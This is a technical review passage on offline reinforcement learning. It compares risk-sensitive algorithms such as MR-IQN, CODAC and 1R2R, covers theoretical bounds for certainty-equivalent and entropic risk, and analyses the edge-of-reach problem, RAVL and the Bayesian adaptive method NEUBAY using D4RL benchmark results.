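O-RAAC and CODAC each compute risk from an estimated return distribution, and a small error in the tail of that distribution can greatly change its CVaR. *Model Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yoo and Woo, 2025) proposed MR-IQN, which considers a set of plausible distributions and minimises the risk under the worst of them. The paper calls this worst value the model risk, a term from finance. The "model" here is the estimated return distribution, as MR-IQN has no dynamics model.

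1. Train several critics, five in the finance and drone tests, each of which predicts a full set of quantiles.
2. Take the lowest mean μ and the largest standard deviation σ that any critic predicts for the actor's action.
3. Pool and sort the critics' quantiles to form a combined distribution. Set the size of the plausible set to the largest distance between this distribution and any one critic's, so that the set grows when the critics disagree.
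4. Among distributions with mean μ and standard deviation σ that lie within this distance of the most pessimistic critic's estimate, find the one with the highest risk. A formula gives the answer. If no such distribution exists, use the most pessimistic critic's own risk.
5. Update the actor to minimise a weight times this risk, plus the squared distance between its action and the recorded one.

When the set is large enough, the worst CVaR is μ − σ√((1 − α)/α). With μ = 60 and σ = 10, it is 50 at α = 0.5 and 30 at α = 0.1. A normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation has CVaRs of 52 and 42. MR-IQN therefore adds the most protection when α is small, because the shape of the tail matters most there.

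The set still depends on the critics. If they all predict a return of 90 with a standard deviation of 2 for an untried action, its score at α = 0.5 is at least 88, however bad the action really is. The imitation loss, the last term in step 5, has to keep the policy away from such actions.

Yoo and Woo tested MR-IQN on simulated currency trading, where borrowing multiplied gains and losses by up to 100, and on share trading, where it multiplied them by 10. In their "self-driving" test, a drone flew to a goal through obstacles and simulated wind. The next table shows the results for CVaR at 0.5, the mean of the worst half of episodes. The third column shows results for a version of MR-IQN that uses the ordinary risk of the critics' estimates but keeps the imitation loss.

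| Test | MR-IQN | No model risk | CODAC | O-RAAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency, worst half | 557 | 454 | 250 | −100 |
| Currency, average | 2,538 | 2,103 | 1,577 | 302 |
| Shares, worst half | 31.2 | 30.9 | 14.0 | 26.1 |
| Shares, average | 74.8 | 80.5 | 37.7 | 78.5 |
| Drone, worst half | 291 | 266 | −426 | −88 |
| Drone, reached the goal | 88% | 82% | 65% | 23% |
| Drone, collided | 12% | 15% | 21% | 68% |

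The trading figures appear to be percentages of the starting balance, which would make the average currency-trading profit about 25 times the money invested. A profit that large suggests that the simulator is a poor guide to real trading.

Yoo and Woo state that MR-IQN reduces risk by 11.2% to 18.5% compared with the best earlier method. The 18.5% matches the currency result for CVaR, where the difference between 557 and 454 is divided by 557. The same calculation gives about 20% for currency with the Wang risk measure, and about 9% for the drone with either measure. None of the main results matches the 11.2%. The currency result for CVaR is uncertain because MR-IQN's score had a standard deviation of 173 across five seeds. The Wang result for currency is clearer, at 1,640 against 1,308, with standard deviations of 58 and 90.

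An ablation on the currency task suggests that TQC matters about as much as the worst-case set. TQC, which pools the critics' quantiles and discards the highest ones before computing targets, is itself a form of pessimism. Without TQC, the CVaR score fell from 557 to 465, about as far as it fell without model risk. Yoo and Woo did not remove the imitation loss, so the ablation does not show how much protection the worst-case set gives without that loss.

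The baselines were also sensitive to their settings. CODAC earned almost nothing on the currency task until Yoo and Woo rescaled its observations, while O-RAAC earned nothing after the same change. They reported each method's better result. In their variant of the point-navigation task, CODAC failed to avoid the risky region, although it had done so in Ma and colleagues' test. Yoo and Woo attribute this failure to CODAC's sensitivity to settings and to the density assumption in its theory.

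Yoo and Woo did not use 1R2R as a baseline in the finance or drone tests because, they explain, it needs to know in advance which observations end an episode. They compare it with MR-IQN only on D4RL, using 1R2R's published scores. MR-IQN averaged 68.6 over the 12 datasets and 1R2R with CVaR averaged 67.8. MR-IQN scored 113 to 1R2R's 91 on walker2d-medium-expert, where imitating recorded actions works well. On halfcheetah-medium-replay, 1R2R scored 66 and MR-IQN scored 46, barely above the best recorded episode's 42. These tasks are deterministic, so the comparison gives no evidence about which algorithm handles environmental risk better.

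Yoo and Woo also object that 1R2R's guarantee holds only when transitions follow a normal distribution. Rigter and colleagues' illustrative formula and the networks in their implementation do assume a normal distribution, but the dual form behind 1R2R holds for any distribution.

### Guarantees for a risk measure plus a penalty

Theorists have proved guarantees for algorithms with the same two parts. These algorithms estimate transition probabilities from the data, apply a risk measure to the value of the next state, and subtract a penalty that is larger where data are scarce. The bounds below limit the shortfall, which is how far the learned policy's risk-adjusted value falls below the best policy's.

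Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, cover a broad class of risk measures. An optimized certainty equivalent of a random return X is

the maximum over b of b + (expected value of u(X − b)),

where u is a concave, non-decreasing utility function. Setting u(t) = −max(−t, 0)/α gives the formula for CVaR from the beginning of the report, with b in place of y. Other choices give the mean and the entropic measure.

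For dynamic risk in a finite problem with H steps and rewards between 0 and 1, the shortfall is at most of the order of

(sum over steps of 1 + 2L · steps remaining) · √(C · S/K),

ignoring logarithms. S is the number of states, K is the number of recorded episodes, and C is the concentrability coefficient of the best policy, so the data need to cover only that policy. L is the steepest slope of u, which is 1 for the mean and 1/α for CVaR. Reducing α from 0.5 to 0.1 therefore makes the bound about five times as large, and keeping the same guarantee takes about 25 times as many episodes. The dual form explains why: an error in the probability of a bad outcome can count up to 1/α times as much.

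For static risk, the algorithm includes a budget in the state and subtracts each reward from that budget, so the policy can depend on the rewards already received. The bound depends on C, S, K and L in the same way, with a small extra error from rounding the budget.

Wang and colleagues also prove a lower bound that applies to every offline algorithm and has the same dependence on C, S and K. Its hard example depends on a rare good outcome, which CVaR ignores, and substituting CVaR's utility function makes the bound zero whenever α is below 1 − 1/(2H). The bound therefore does not show that the factor 1/α is unavoidable.

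The entropic measure has a much higher cost of caution. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Pessimism Meets Risk*, apply it to the total return in linear models, where d known features of each state and action determine the reward and the transition probabilities through linear formulas. Writing β > 0 for risk aversion (the papers use different signs), their first bound on the shortfall is proportional to

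d · (e^(βH) − 1)/β · (expected uncertainty about the features along the best policy's path).

The uncertainty term is small if the data contain many similar features. The theorem does not require the data to cover anything in particular, but the bound is weak if they do not cover the best policy's path. With H = 10, the middle factor is 10 in the risk-neutral limit, 17 at β = 0.1 and about 22,000 at β = 1. With enough data covering every direction in feature space, the d in the bound becomes √d. A third bound, for an algorithm that gives less weight to noisy observations, can be tighter still under these conditions.

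Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, a paper dated November 26, 2026, show that exponential growth is unavoidable in the worst case when the learner applies the entropic measure at every step. To bring the shortfall below ε, any algorithm needs a number of samples at least proportional to

S · C · (e^x + e^(−x) − 2) / ((1 − γ)β²ε²), where x = β/(1 − γ).

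C is again a coefficient for the best policy alone, but it caps how much any one frequently visited state can count. At γ = 0.99, the data requirement is 1.09 times the risk-neutral one for β = 0.01, 5.9 times for β = 0.05 and 220 times for β = 0.1. It grows because a very risk-averse learner puts more weight on outcomes too rare to appear in a dataset of ordinary size.

Bahrami and colleagues' own algorithm subtracts a penalty based on counts, and its upper bound has the same exponential growth. The algorithm needs less coverage than Zhang, Hu and Li's entropic algorithm, whose bound contained e^(2x) instead of e^x. But the new bound also divides by the frequency of the state that the best policy visits least. If the best hopper policy never falls, it visits fallen states with frequency zero, and the bound becomes infinite.

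### Separate controls and a single control

The main advantage of separate controls is that a user can be cautious about missing data without being cautious about noise. Someone who cares only about average returns can run CODAC with the mean objective and keep its penalty. On Ant, changing CODAC's objective from CVaR to the mean raised the average return from −456 to −433 but lowered the return in the worst tenth of episodes from −687 to −847. In 1R2R, setting α = 1 removes the explicit protection against both missing data and noise. A composite risk measure would let users of a model-based algorithm control the two separately.

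A separate data constraint adds a second setting, which the user has to choose without testing policies in the real environment. Ma and colleagues, however, chose CODAC's penalty by running policies in the simulator. The theory also implies that the two settings are linked. In Wang and colleagues' algorithm, the part of the penalty that covers errors in the transition probabilities is proportional to 1/α for CVaR, so a user who lowers α must also raise the penalty to keep the guarantee. Yoo and Woo, by contrast, list one weight for the imitation loss in each type of task, whatever the risk measure.

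A separate constraint can also rule out good behaviour. An imitation loss penalises any departure from the recorded actions, even when the critics estimate the result correctly. CODAC's penalty on the whole return distribution can have a similar effect. In a scheduling problem where the goal was a low average completion time, *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality* (2025) replaced a CQL penalty on the mean with CODAC's penalty. Most moderate penalty strengths made the results 2% to 5.3% worse, and the strongest made training unstable. The paper's explanation is that the extra constraint can stop the learner from combining good parts of different recorded episodes. It adds that users who care about the tail may still benefit.

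Existing comparisons between 1R2R and these three algorithms cannot show which arrangement is better, because 1R2R also uses a dynamics model and the others do not. A fairer test would add a second risk setting to 1R2R and change nothing else.

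## Replacing the learned model with the true dynamics

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Sims, Lu and colleagues, 2024) replaced the learned ensemble with the simulator's true transitions and rewards, and the policies got much worse on most of D4RL's locomotion datasets. MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE all treat errors in the learned model as the main obstacle to offline learning, but if that were right, using the true dynamics would have removed the obstacle.

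### Scores with a perfect model

The rest of the procedure, including short rollouts from recorded states and soft actor-critic, stayed the same. D4RL's robots move deterministically, so a perfect model predicts no noise, and an ensemble of perfect models would make identical predictions. The penalties in MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE are therefore zero whatever their weights, so Sims and colleagues treat the three algorithms as one. The table compares these runs with MOBILE's scores under a learned model.

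| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | True dynamics, penalty zero |
|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 74.6 | 72.2 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 |
| hopper-medium | 106.6 | 17.2 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 |
| walker2d-medium | 87.7 | 7.2 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 |
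| Average | 96.7 | 38.5 |

The first version of the paper, by Sims, Lu and Teh (2024), also covers the random datasets, where the true dynamics gave 35.2 on halfcheetah, 9.5 on hopper and −0.4 on walker2d. On seven of the 12 datasets, scores with the true dynamics were at least 70% lower than MOPO's later scores. The paper's claim that existing methods "completely fail" fits walker2d and most of the hopper data, but not halfcheetah, where scores fell little except on medium-expert. Sims and colleagues do not explain this difference.

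The claim is also doubtful for MOReL. Its published hopper runs used rollouts of up to 400 steps, and the paper's proposed cause depends on rollouts being short.

In a second experiment, Sims and colleagues gradually varied the model's accuracy on walker2d-medium-expert. They mixed its predicted next states and rewards, in different proportions, with the true ones to make it more accurate and with a random model's to make it less accurate. MOPO failed as the predictions approached the truth, even though they retuned its penalty weight for the intermediate models, over values from 1 to 200.

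### States that serve only as targets

The proposed cause is the way short rollouts feed the critic. Consider four postures of the hopper in a row:

A → B → C → D

The dataset contains A and B, and rollouts last two steps. In each posture, the hopper can stay or move one posture to the right.

1. A rollout from A can reach C on its second step. A rollout from B can reach C on its first step and D on its second.
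2. The stored transitions therefore include A → B, B → C and C → D, but none that starts in D, because every rollout that reaches D stops there.
3. The critic updates its estimate for the posture where a transition starts, using its estimate for the posture where the transition ends. It updates A, B and C, and it uses D only as a target.
4. Suppose the hopper soon falls from D, so that D's true value is 2, but the untrained critic happens to output 50. With γ = 0.9 and no reward for moving, the move from C to D gets a value of 45, and the move from B to C gets 40.5.
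5. If staying in B is worth 10, the actor now prefers to head for D. More rollouts end there, and none of them can correct the 50.

Sims and colleagues call D an edge-of-reach state. The value estimates for such states have arbitrary errors, and the actor seeks out the states whose values are overestimated, just as it favours overestimated actions. Model-free methods have the same problem with actions missing from the data. Rollouts let the learner try any action in the states it passes through, but not in the states where it always has to stop.

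A fixed error of 48 would make the policy bad but would not make the values explode. The explosion needs a further step, which Ni and colleagues describe. The critic is a neural network with shared parameters, so updates at C also change its output at D. As a rough calculation, suppose that each increase of 1 in the value at C raises the value at D by g. This raises C's target by γg. If γg is greater than 1, each round of updates is larger than the last and the values grow exponentially. With γ = 0.99, a g of 1.02 is enough.

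The formal definition assumes deterministic transitions. Let rollouts of length k start from the recorded states, and let ρ_t,π(s) be the probability density of state s after t steps under policy π. A state s is edge-of-reach if

ρ_k,π(s) > 0 for some policy π, but ρ_t,π(s) = 0 for every policy π and every t from 1 to k − 1.

For random transitions, a small threshold ε replaces the zero. The printed range should begin at t = 0, because the critic also updates the recorded states from which rollouts start. With one-step rollouts, the printed definition would count every state reachable in one step, including recorded ones.

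Sims and colleagues also prove that an error of ε at the last state of a k-step rollout can raise the estimate at step t by as much as γ^(k−t) · ε. With γ = 0.99 and five-step rollouts, an error of 100 at the last state can still raise the estimate at step 1 by about 96, so discounting barely reduces the error over such short rollouts.

### Rewards far too small to explain the values

The experiment with a perfect model shows that this failure can occur without model error, but it does not show that the same failure causes poor performance with a learned model. To examine that case, Sims and colleagues ran the standard procedure with a learned ensemble and no penalty. On walker2d-medium-expert, performance was poor and the critic's values rose past 10¹⁰.

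A constant reward of r per step has a discounted total of r/(1 − γ), or 100r with γ = 0.99. For falsely predicted rewards to produce a value of 10¹⁰, the model would have to predict about 10⁸ per step. The rewards in the rollouts were far smaller.

| Dataset | Average reward per step, model | Average reward per step, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|
| halfcheetah-medium | 4.89 | 5.01 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 2.37 | 2.44 |
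| walker2d-medium-expert | 3.96 | 3.96 |

At 3.96 per step, the discounted total is about 400. The model did not overestimate rewards on any of the three datasets, so exaggerated rewards cannot have caused the explosion.

Model error could still have contributed. If the model predicts an impossible posture as the next state, the critic has probably never trained on that posture, and the critic's value estimate there is as arbitrary as at D. A wrong transition can therefore cause a value error even when every predicted reward is reasonable. The comparison also cannot detect ordinary model exploitation, which might reduce a policy's return by 20%, because the explosion would hide an effect of that size.

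### Correcting the values in a toy environment

The most direct evidence comes from an environment simple enough that the experimenters know the true values. The state is a point in the plane and the action is a small displacement, so s′ = s + a. In the first version's description, each action moves the point by at most one unit, and the reward falls off exponentially with distance from a fixed goal. Episodes last 30 steps and start in a square that extends two units from the centre in each direction. The experimenters trained soft actor-critic on the true dynamics, but with rollouts of only 10 steps. Along either axis, the edge-of-reach states are those between 11 and 12 units from the centre.

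Performance improved for about 25 epochs, then declined as the policy shifted toward states and actions it had not tried. After about 160 epochs, the rollouts reached edge-of-reach states, the values grew without limit, and the final policy moved toward an arbitrary point at the edge regardless of reward.

Sims and colleagues then repeated the training, but substituted the true value whenever a target used the value of an edge-of-reach state. The substitution affected only 0.4% of states over training, and the agent learned a successful policy. Because nothing else changed, the result shows that errors at those states caused the collapse in this environment. Nobody can make the same correction on the hopper without knowing its true values, so the evidence for D4RL remains less direct.

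### RAVL: pessimism about the critics

The paper's remedy, reach-aware value learning (RAVL), leaves the model unpenalised and trains more critics. Each critic moves towards the target

r + γ · (the lowest of the N critics' estimates of Q(s′,a′)).

Where the critics have trained on plenty of transitions, they agree, so taking the minimum changes the value estimate little. At an edge-of-reach state, their outputs depend on their random starting weights, so they differ widely and the lowest is probably not an overestimate. RAVL also adds a loss term from EDAC, a model-free algorithm, to keep the critics from becoming too similar. RAVL used ten critics on every D4RL dataset except hopper-medium-expert, which needed 30.

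For normally distributed estimates, the lowest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, about the same as CVaR at α = 0.15. The lower of two, which soft actor-critic usually uses, is only 0.56 below. The failed runs with the true dynamics already used two critics, so this smaller deduction was not enough to prevent failure.

In the toy environment, RAVL performed as well as substituting the true values, and its critics' value estimates differed from one another much more at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere. The next table gives its D4RL scores, averaged over the medium, medium-replay and medium-expert datasets.

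| Robot | MOBILE, learned | Penalty methods, true | RAVL, learned | RAVL, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfcheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |
| All nine datasets | 96.7 | 38.5 | 93.8 | 96.0 |

RAVL works with both the learned model and the true dynamics. With a learned model, it averages 77.3 across all 12 datasets, compared with 80.0 for MOBILE and 76.0 for EDAC. Its advantage over EDAC is largest on halfcheetah-medium (78.7 against 65.9) and halfcheetah-medium-replay (74.9 against 61.3). EDAC trains its critics only on recorded transitions, so their value estimates diverge for any action unlike the recorded ones. RAVL's critics also train on the policy's own actions in the model, so RAVL mainly penalises the states where rollouts end and leaves the policy freer to depart from the data.

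Sims and colleagues retuned one RAVL setting, the weight of the diversity term, for the true dynamics. On walker2d-medium-expert the best weight changed from 1 to 200. This weakens the claim that RAVL is ready for better models, since an offline user would not know that the weight had to change. The penalty methods could not be retuned in the same way, because their penalty is zero under the true dynamics, whatever its weight.

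### Do penalties correct model error or value error?

Sims and colleagues conclude that uncertainty penalties work on D4RL mainly by accident. Edge-of-reach states tend to be far from the data, where model uncertainty also tends to be higher, so a penalty meant for model uncertainty lowers the values of these states too. As evidence, they report correlations between MOPO's penalty and the variance of RAVL's critics of 0.49 on hopper-medium-replay, 0.43 on walker2d-medium-expert and 0.27 on halfcheetah-medium.

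These correlations are modest: even in the highest, one quantity accounts for only about a quarter of the variance in the other. Lu and colleagues found higher correlations between MOPO's statistic and the model's actual error, even on policies that exploit the model. The two sets of figures use different measures and data, but they give no reason to think that the penalty tracks value error better than model error, and it could be correcting both.

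RAVL's small gain from a perfect model, 2.2 points on average, is a better argument for the paper's conclusion. If model errors were reducing RAVL's scores much, removing them should have helped more. But with the true dynamics RAVL kept the same short rollouts, which were one step long on six of these nine datasets, so it had little opportunity to benefit from accurate predictions further ahead.

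Results from other settings suggest that model error still matters. On V-D4RL, a benchmark where the agent sees images and the model predicts in a learned compressed representation, Sims and colleagues kept an ordinary penalty on model disagreement because RAVL did better with it. Kidambi and colleagues' hopper test, which used much longer rollouts, also showed model exploitation when there was no threshold. Sims and colleagues accept that the two problems can occur together, and say RAVL is enough on the main benchmarks because the models there are very accurate.

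Which error dominates probably depends on rollout length. According to *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (2025), short rollouts make the learner bootstrap often, so biases in the values accumulate, while long rollouts accumulate errors in the model. Ni and colleagues (2026) agree that overestimation from short rollouts is a separate failure from compounding model error. They extend the error bound to policies with memory and propose long rollouts as a different remedy.

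The finding also applies to some algorithms in this field more than others. MOPO, MOReL and MOBILE measure uncertainty only through the dynamics model. CBOP's deduction also includes disagreement among its critics, which a perfect model would not remove, so CBOP should keep some of the protection that RAVL has. RAMBO's adversarial training would distort even a perfect model from the start, and could still make states outside the data look bad. Both expectations are untested, because Sims and colleagues ran neither algorithm with the true dynamics.

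### What this implies for risk-averse sampling

Sims and colleagues did not test 1R2R, so its behaviour under a perfect model has to be inferred from the algorithm. In a deterministic environment, the ten candidate next states would be identical, so reweighting them would change nothing and α would have no effect. 1R2R would then become MBPO with two critics and rollouts of one or five steps, which is essentially the procedure that failed.

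The same kind of failure is therefore likely, but its severity is hard to predict. 1R2R draws half of each batch from real data. With a learned ensemble but no risk-averse sampling, its values diverged on only three of the 12 D4RL datasets. Rigter and colleagues attributed the divergence to distributional shift. Edge-of-reach states could also explain it, and the published results are not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

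Problems could begin well before the model is perfect. As the networks improve, the candidates move closer together and the same α subtracts less. A user can lower α to compensate, but the most cautious setting can only take the worst of the ten candidates. For normally distributed values, this subtracts 1.54 standard deviations, nine times the deduction at α = 0.9. If the spread shrinks to less than a ninth of its original size, no value of α can restore the original deduction at α = 0.9.

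In a noisy environment, even a perfect model produces different candidates, so some protection remains. The amount depends on where the candidates fall. For example, the critic might correctly assign a value of 60 to every state it has trained on and wrongly assign 500 to every edge-of-reach state.

| Candidates at edge-of-reach states | Ordinary average | CVaR, α = 0.9 | CVaR, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
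| 2 of 10 | 148 | 109 | 60 |
| 5 of 10 | 280 | 256 | 60 |
| 10 of 10 | 500 | 500 | 500 |

Risk-averse sampling removes the overestimate completely only if the critic has trained on at least a fraction α of the candidate states. At α = 0.9, the setting that worked best on most D4RL datasets, that means nine of the ten candidates. If an action always leads to states the critic has not trained on, no α helps, because all the candidates look equally good. RAVL could still lower the estimate in that case, because it compares critics rather than next states.

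Noise may also reduce the problem, since random pushes sometimes carry a rollout to a distant state before its last step, which lets the critic learn from what follows. It does not always prevent the problem, however. When Rigter and colleagues removed risk-averse sampling on the robots in the wind, the values diverged on three of the 12 datasets, all for walker2d. Full 1R2R did not diverge on any of them, but its learned models still made different predictions, so the test does not show whether the wind alone would have provided enough spread.

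## Learning without an uncertainty penalty (NEUBAY)

RAVL removes the penalty on model uncertainty but still lowers the critics' estimates. Ni and colleagues' algorithm NEUBAY, short for "neutral Bayesian", subtracts nothing for uncertainty. It maximises the average return over an ensemble of models, and its policy has a memory, so it can learn during an episode which model fits the real environment.

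### Policies that adapt after deployment

In *Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive*, Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues (2022) pointed out that a policy keeps receiving information after training ends. In their example, a driver's dataset contains many trips on main roads and a few on a shorter side street. A pessimistic policy always takes the main road, whereas an adaptive policy can start down the side street and turn back if the traffic is bad.

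Their objective is the average return over all models that are plausible given the data, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Maximising it is like playing a game in which someone draws one model at the start of each episode and hides the choice. The current state is not enough to choose the best action, because earlier transitions contain evidence about the hidden model. Ghosh and colleagues prove that an optimal policy needs only the current state and a weight for each model. Each transition multiplies a model's weight by the probability the model assigned to that transition, and the weights are then rescaled to sum to 1. If two equally likely models assigned probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to the observed transition, their weights become 0.8 and 0.2. After a second such transition, they are about 0.94 and 0.06.

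1R2R starts from a similar posterior but picks a new network at every step. Earlier steps in the episode therefore don't help predict which network comes next, so memory would be useless.

Memory can greatly improve an agent's return. Suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with n steps to either end, receives a reward of −1 per step, and knows that the exit is at one end but not which. An agent with memory walks to one end and, if there is no exit, walks back to the other. This takes n or 3n steps, for an average return of −2n. An agent without memory cannot tell whether it has already checked an end, so it has to wander at random, and its return is at best −n²/2. With n = 100, the return is −200 with memory and at best −5,000 without it.

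The gains in experiments were smaller. The paper's algorithm, APE-V, reweights an ensemble of value functions during the episode and has no dynamics model. After training on 1,000 mazes, it solved 79% of new ones, compared with 75% for a conservative version. On walker2d-medium it scored 90.3, against 87.9 for a similar algorithm that doesn't adapt. Ghosh and colleagues call the improvement on D4RL relatively minor and suggest that its datasets rarely leave several clearly different hypotheses open. APE-V also learned its value functions with a pessimistic method, so these tests could not show whether a learner can do without pessimism.

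### A bandit with one unseen arm

Ni and colleagues illustrate the case against penalties with a two-armed bandit, a task with two actions and no states. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The dataset contains ten episodes of 100 pulls each, all on this arm. Reward models trained on these data differ about ten times as much in their predictions for the unseen arm as for the known one.

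With a large enough penalty on disagreement, the agent always pulls the known arm and averages 0.5 per pull, even if the unseen arm nearly always pays. The Bayesian agent tries the unseen arm first and then keeps pulling whichever arm seems better. In tests with five different payout rates for the unseen arm, the Bayesian agent did slightly worse than the penalised agent when that arm was bad and much better when it was good.

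A simple invented rule shows why the trade is so favourable. The agent pulls the unseen arm ten times, keeps pulling it if it pays out more than five times, and otherwise returns to the known arm. The table gives expected totals over 100 pulls for the same five payout rates.

| Payout rate of the unseen arm | Always the known arm | Ten trials, then choose |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 45 |
| 0.30 | 50 | 47 |
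| 0.55 | 50 | 53 |
| 0.70 | 50 | 67 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 99 |

The trial loses at most about 5 points because it uses only ten pulls and the agent can always switch back. The benefit can last for the remaining 90 pulls. If the data had come from an expert who already used the better arm, exploring could only have reduced the reward.

Ni and colleagues also prove that there are datasets for which the best Bayesian policy beats the best robust one. This is because the two approaches measure coverage differently. The robust coefficient depends on the worst plausible model, so it is infinite if one model fits all the data but is wrong somewhere the policy goes. The Bayesian coefficient averages over the posterior, so a model with 1% probability has only a small effect. However, the Bayesian guarantee needs the data to cover, in this weaker sense, both the best policy and the Bayesian policy itself.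 The theorem is also a limited argument against pessimism, because the step showing that the robust policy does badly applies to any memoryless policy learned from the same data.

### The algorithm

1. Train 128 dynamics networks and keep the 100 that predict held-out transitions best.

2. Draw a recorded episode up to a random step, and draw one network. Use that network for the whole rollout.

3. Give the policy the recorded steps, then let it continue in the network's predictions. The policy is recurrent, which means that it carries a summary of earlier states, actions and rewards from step to step.

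4. At each step, measure the disagreement between the 100 networks' mean predictions. Stop the rollout when this exceeds the largest disagreement at any recorded state and action. Otherwise continue until the episode ends.

5. Train a recurrent actor and critic on the recorded and generated steps, then return to step 2.

Using one network throughout a rollout lets the policy learn to adapt to that network's dynamics. For example, if the networks predict different levels of friction under the hopper's foot, the friction stays consistent within each rollout, and the policy can learn to infer its level and adjust its gait.

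In step 4, NEUBAY still uses uncertainty to limit where it relies on the model. MOReL has a similar threshold but normally adds a large negative reward beyond it, whereas NEUBAY uses the critic to estimate the rest of the return. NEUBAY therefore does not automatically penalise a policy for heading into unfamiliar states.

Long rollouts also require predicted states that do not grow exponentially. NEUBAY's networks use layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's outputs to a fixed overall size. If the last hidden layer has k units and the output weights have norm ‖W‖, the predicted state can move by at most √k · ‖W‖ in one step. Over H steps it can move by at most H times as much, so its growth is at most linear. This prevents the worst failures but does not make the predictions accurate. Ni and colleagues replayed recorded actions in the learned models for 18 combinations of training and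 test data. The largest errors exploded in 16 of them without layer normalisation and in none with it.

NEUBAY keeps two other safeguards. On 11 of the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets, the best setting gave recorded steps at least half the weight in the training loss. The critic's targets also use the lower of two estimates, drawn from ten critics. Ni and colleagues do not count this rule as explicit conservatism, because online algorithms also use it to stabilise training. Switching to standard soft actor-critic lowered the average score on these datasets from 80.1 to 70.3, but this does not test learning without the rule, because soft actor-critic uses it too. The experiments therefore support learning without an uncertainty penalty, but not learning without any form of pessimism.

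### Why long rollouts reduce overestimation

Short rollouts make the critic depend on its own estimates at states it never trains on, which is the edge-of-reach problem. Long rollouts reduce that dependence. With a rollout of H steps, the target for the first state consists of H predicted rewards and γ^H times the critic's estimate for the last state, as in CBOP's longer targets. At most a fraction γ^H of an error in that estimate reaches the first state, by the bound that Sims and colleagues proved for short rollouts. The next table gives this fraction for γ = 0.99. Its last column gives the average over all states in the rollout, since most of the error still reaches those near the end.

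| Rollout length | Share of the error at the first state | Average share over the rollout |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 97% |
| 64 | 53% | 73% |
| 256 | 8% | 36% |
| 512 | 0.6% | 19% |

This calculation compares the critic's estimate with the policy's true value inside the learned model. It leaves out the model's errors, which tend to grow with rollout length. NEUBAY relies on the threshold to control these errors.

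The experimental results match the calculation. With the standard threshold, rollouts were far longer than in most earlier work. On 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps. The following averages are for the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets.

| Rollout rule | Average score |
|---|---|
| Stop at the largest disagreement in the data | 80.1 |
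| Always 256 steps | 70.6 |
| Always 10 steps | 24.8 |
| Always 3 steps | 14.8 |

Lowering the threshold had the same effect as shortening the rollouts. When rollouts stopped at the 90th percentile of disagreement in the data, they lasted roughly 1 to 10 steps and the average score fell to 22.5. Across all benchmarks, NEUBAY scored 5 or less on 16 of the 28 datasets in this test, and the critic's estimates in these runs were far above the policies' actual returns. Halfcheetah was an exception, as it mostly was in Sims and colleagues' test. NEUBAY scored about 109 on its medium-expert data with either threshold.

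Other researchers have also lengthened rollouts. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* trains a model to predict the result of several actions at once, so that fewer predictions build on one another. *ADM-v2* (Lin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) runs whole episodes inside the model. According to Ni and colleagues, ADM-v2 does well with an uncertainty penalty, but very long rollouts can hurt it when the penalty is light. This is a reason to stop rollouts early when there is no penalty.

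### Results on 33 datasets

Ni and colleagues group their datasets by the quality of the recorded behaviour and by how much of the environment it covers. They count NEUBAY among the best methods on a dataset if the difference between its average and the highest one is not statistically significant.

| Data | Datasets | NEUBAY among the best |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 11 | 5 |
| Medium quality, moderate coverage | 7 | 5 |
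| Medium quality, narrow coverage | 15 | 3 |

The low-quality group includes data from random and weak policies. Medium-replay and medium-expert data have moderate coverage, while data from a single medium policy have narrow coverage. The pattern fits the bandit example, where exploring helps if the data leave out better actions. But the low-quality results are mixed, with scores of zero on three of the 11 datasets. The test is also less likely to detect a lower score when results vary widely between runs. On hopper-random, NEUBAY averaged 24.5 over six runs with a standard deviation of 28.5, so the test could not distinguish its score from VIPO's 33.4.

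NEUBAY had the highest average score on seven of the 33 datasets, but on each benchmark as a whole, at least one conservative model-based algorithm did better.

| Benchmark | Datasets | NEUBAY | Best conservative model-based algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion | 12 | 80.1 | VIPO, 83.6 |
| NeoRL locomotion | 9 | 64.7 | VIPO, 73.3 |
| Adroit, a robotic hand and arm | 6 | 21.1 | MoMo, 28.1 |
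| AntMaze | 6 | 28.8 | LEQ, 64.9 |

The next table compares NEUBAY with four leading algorithms on D4RL locomotion, with results averaged over the three robots. SUMO bases its penalty on distance to the nearest recorded transitions, and ADMPO's model can predict several steps ahead at once.

| Data | NEUBAY | VIPO | SUMO | ADMPO | MOBILE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 31.9 | 32.0 | 31.2 | 33.4 | 29.7 |
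| Medium | 79.7 | 93.6 | 94.4 | 90.9 | 89.6 |
| Medium-replay | 94.0 | 95.1 | 88.1 | 89.2 | 88.5 |
| Medium-expert | 115.0 | 113.6 | 112.4 | 110.4 | 112.0 |
| All 12 datasets | 80.1 | 83.6 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 80.0 |

NEUBAY falls behind only on the medium data, mainly on the hopper, where it scored 54.2 to VIPO's 107.7. Without that dataset, NEUBAY's average would be higher than VIPO's. PSPO, by Lin and colleagues, also has no uncertainty penalty and about matches VIPO's average, so a method can reach a top score without the penalty.

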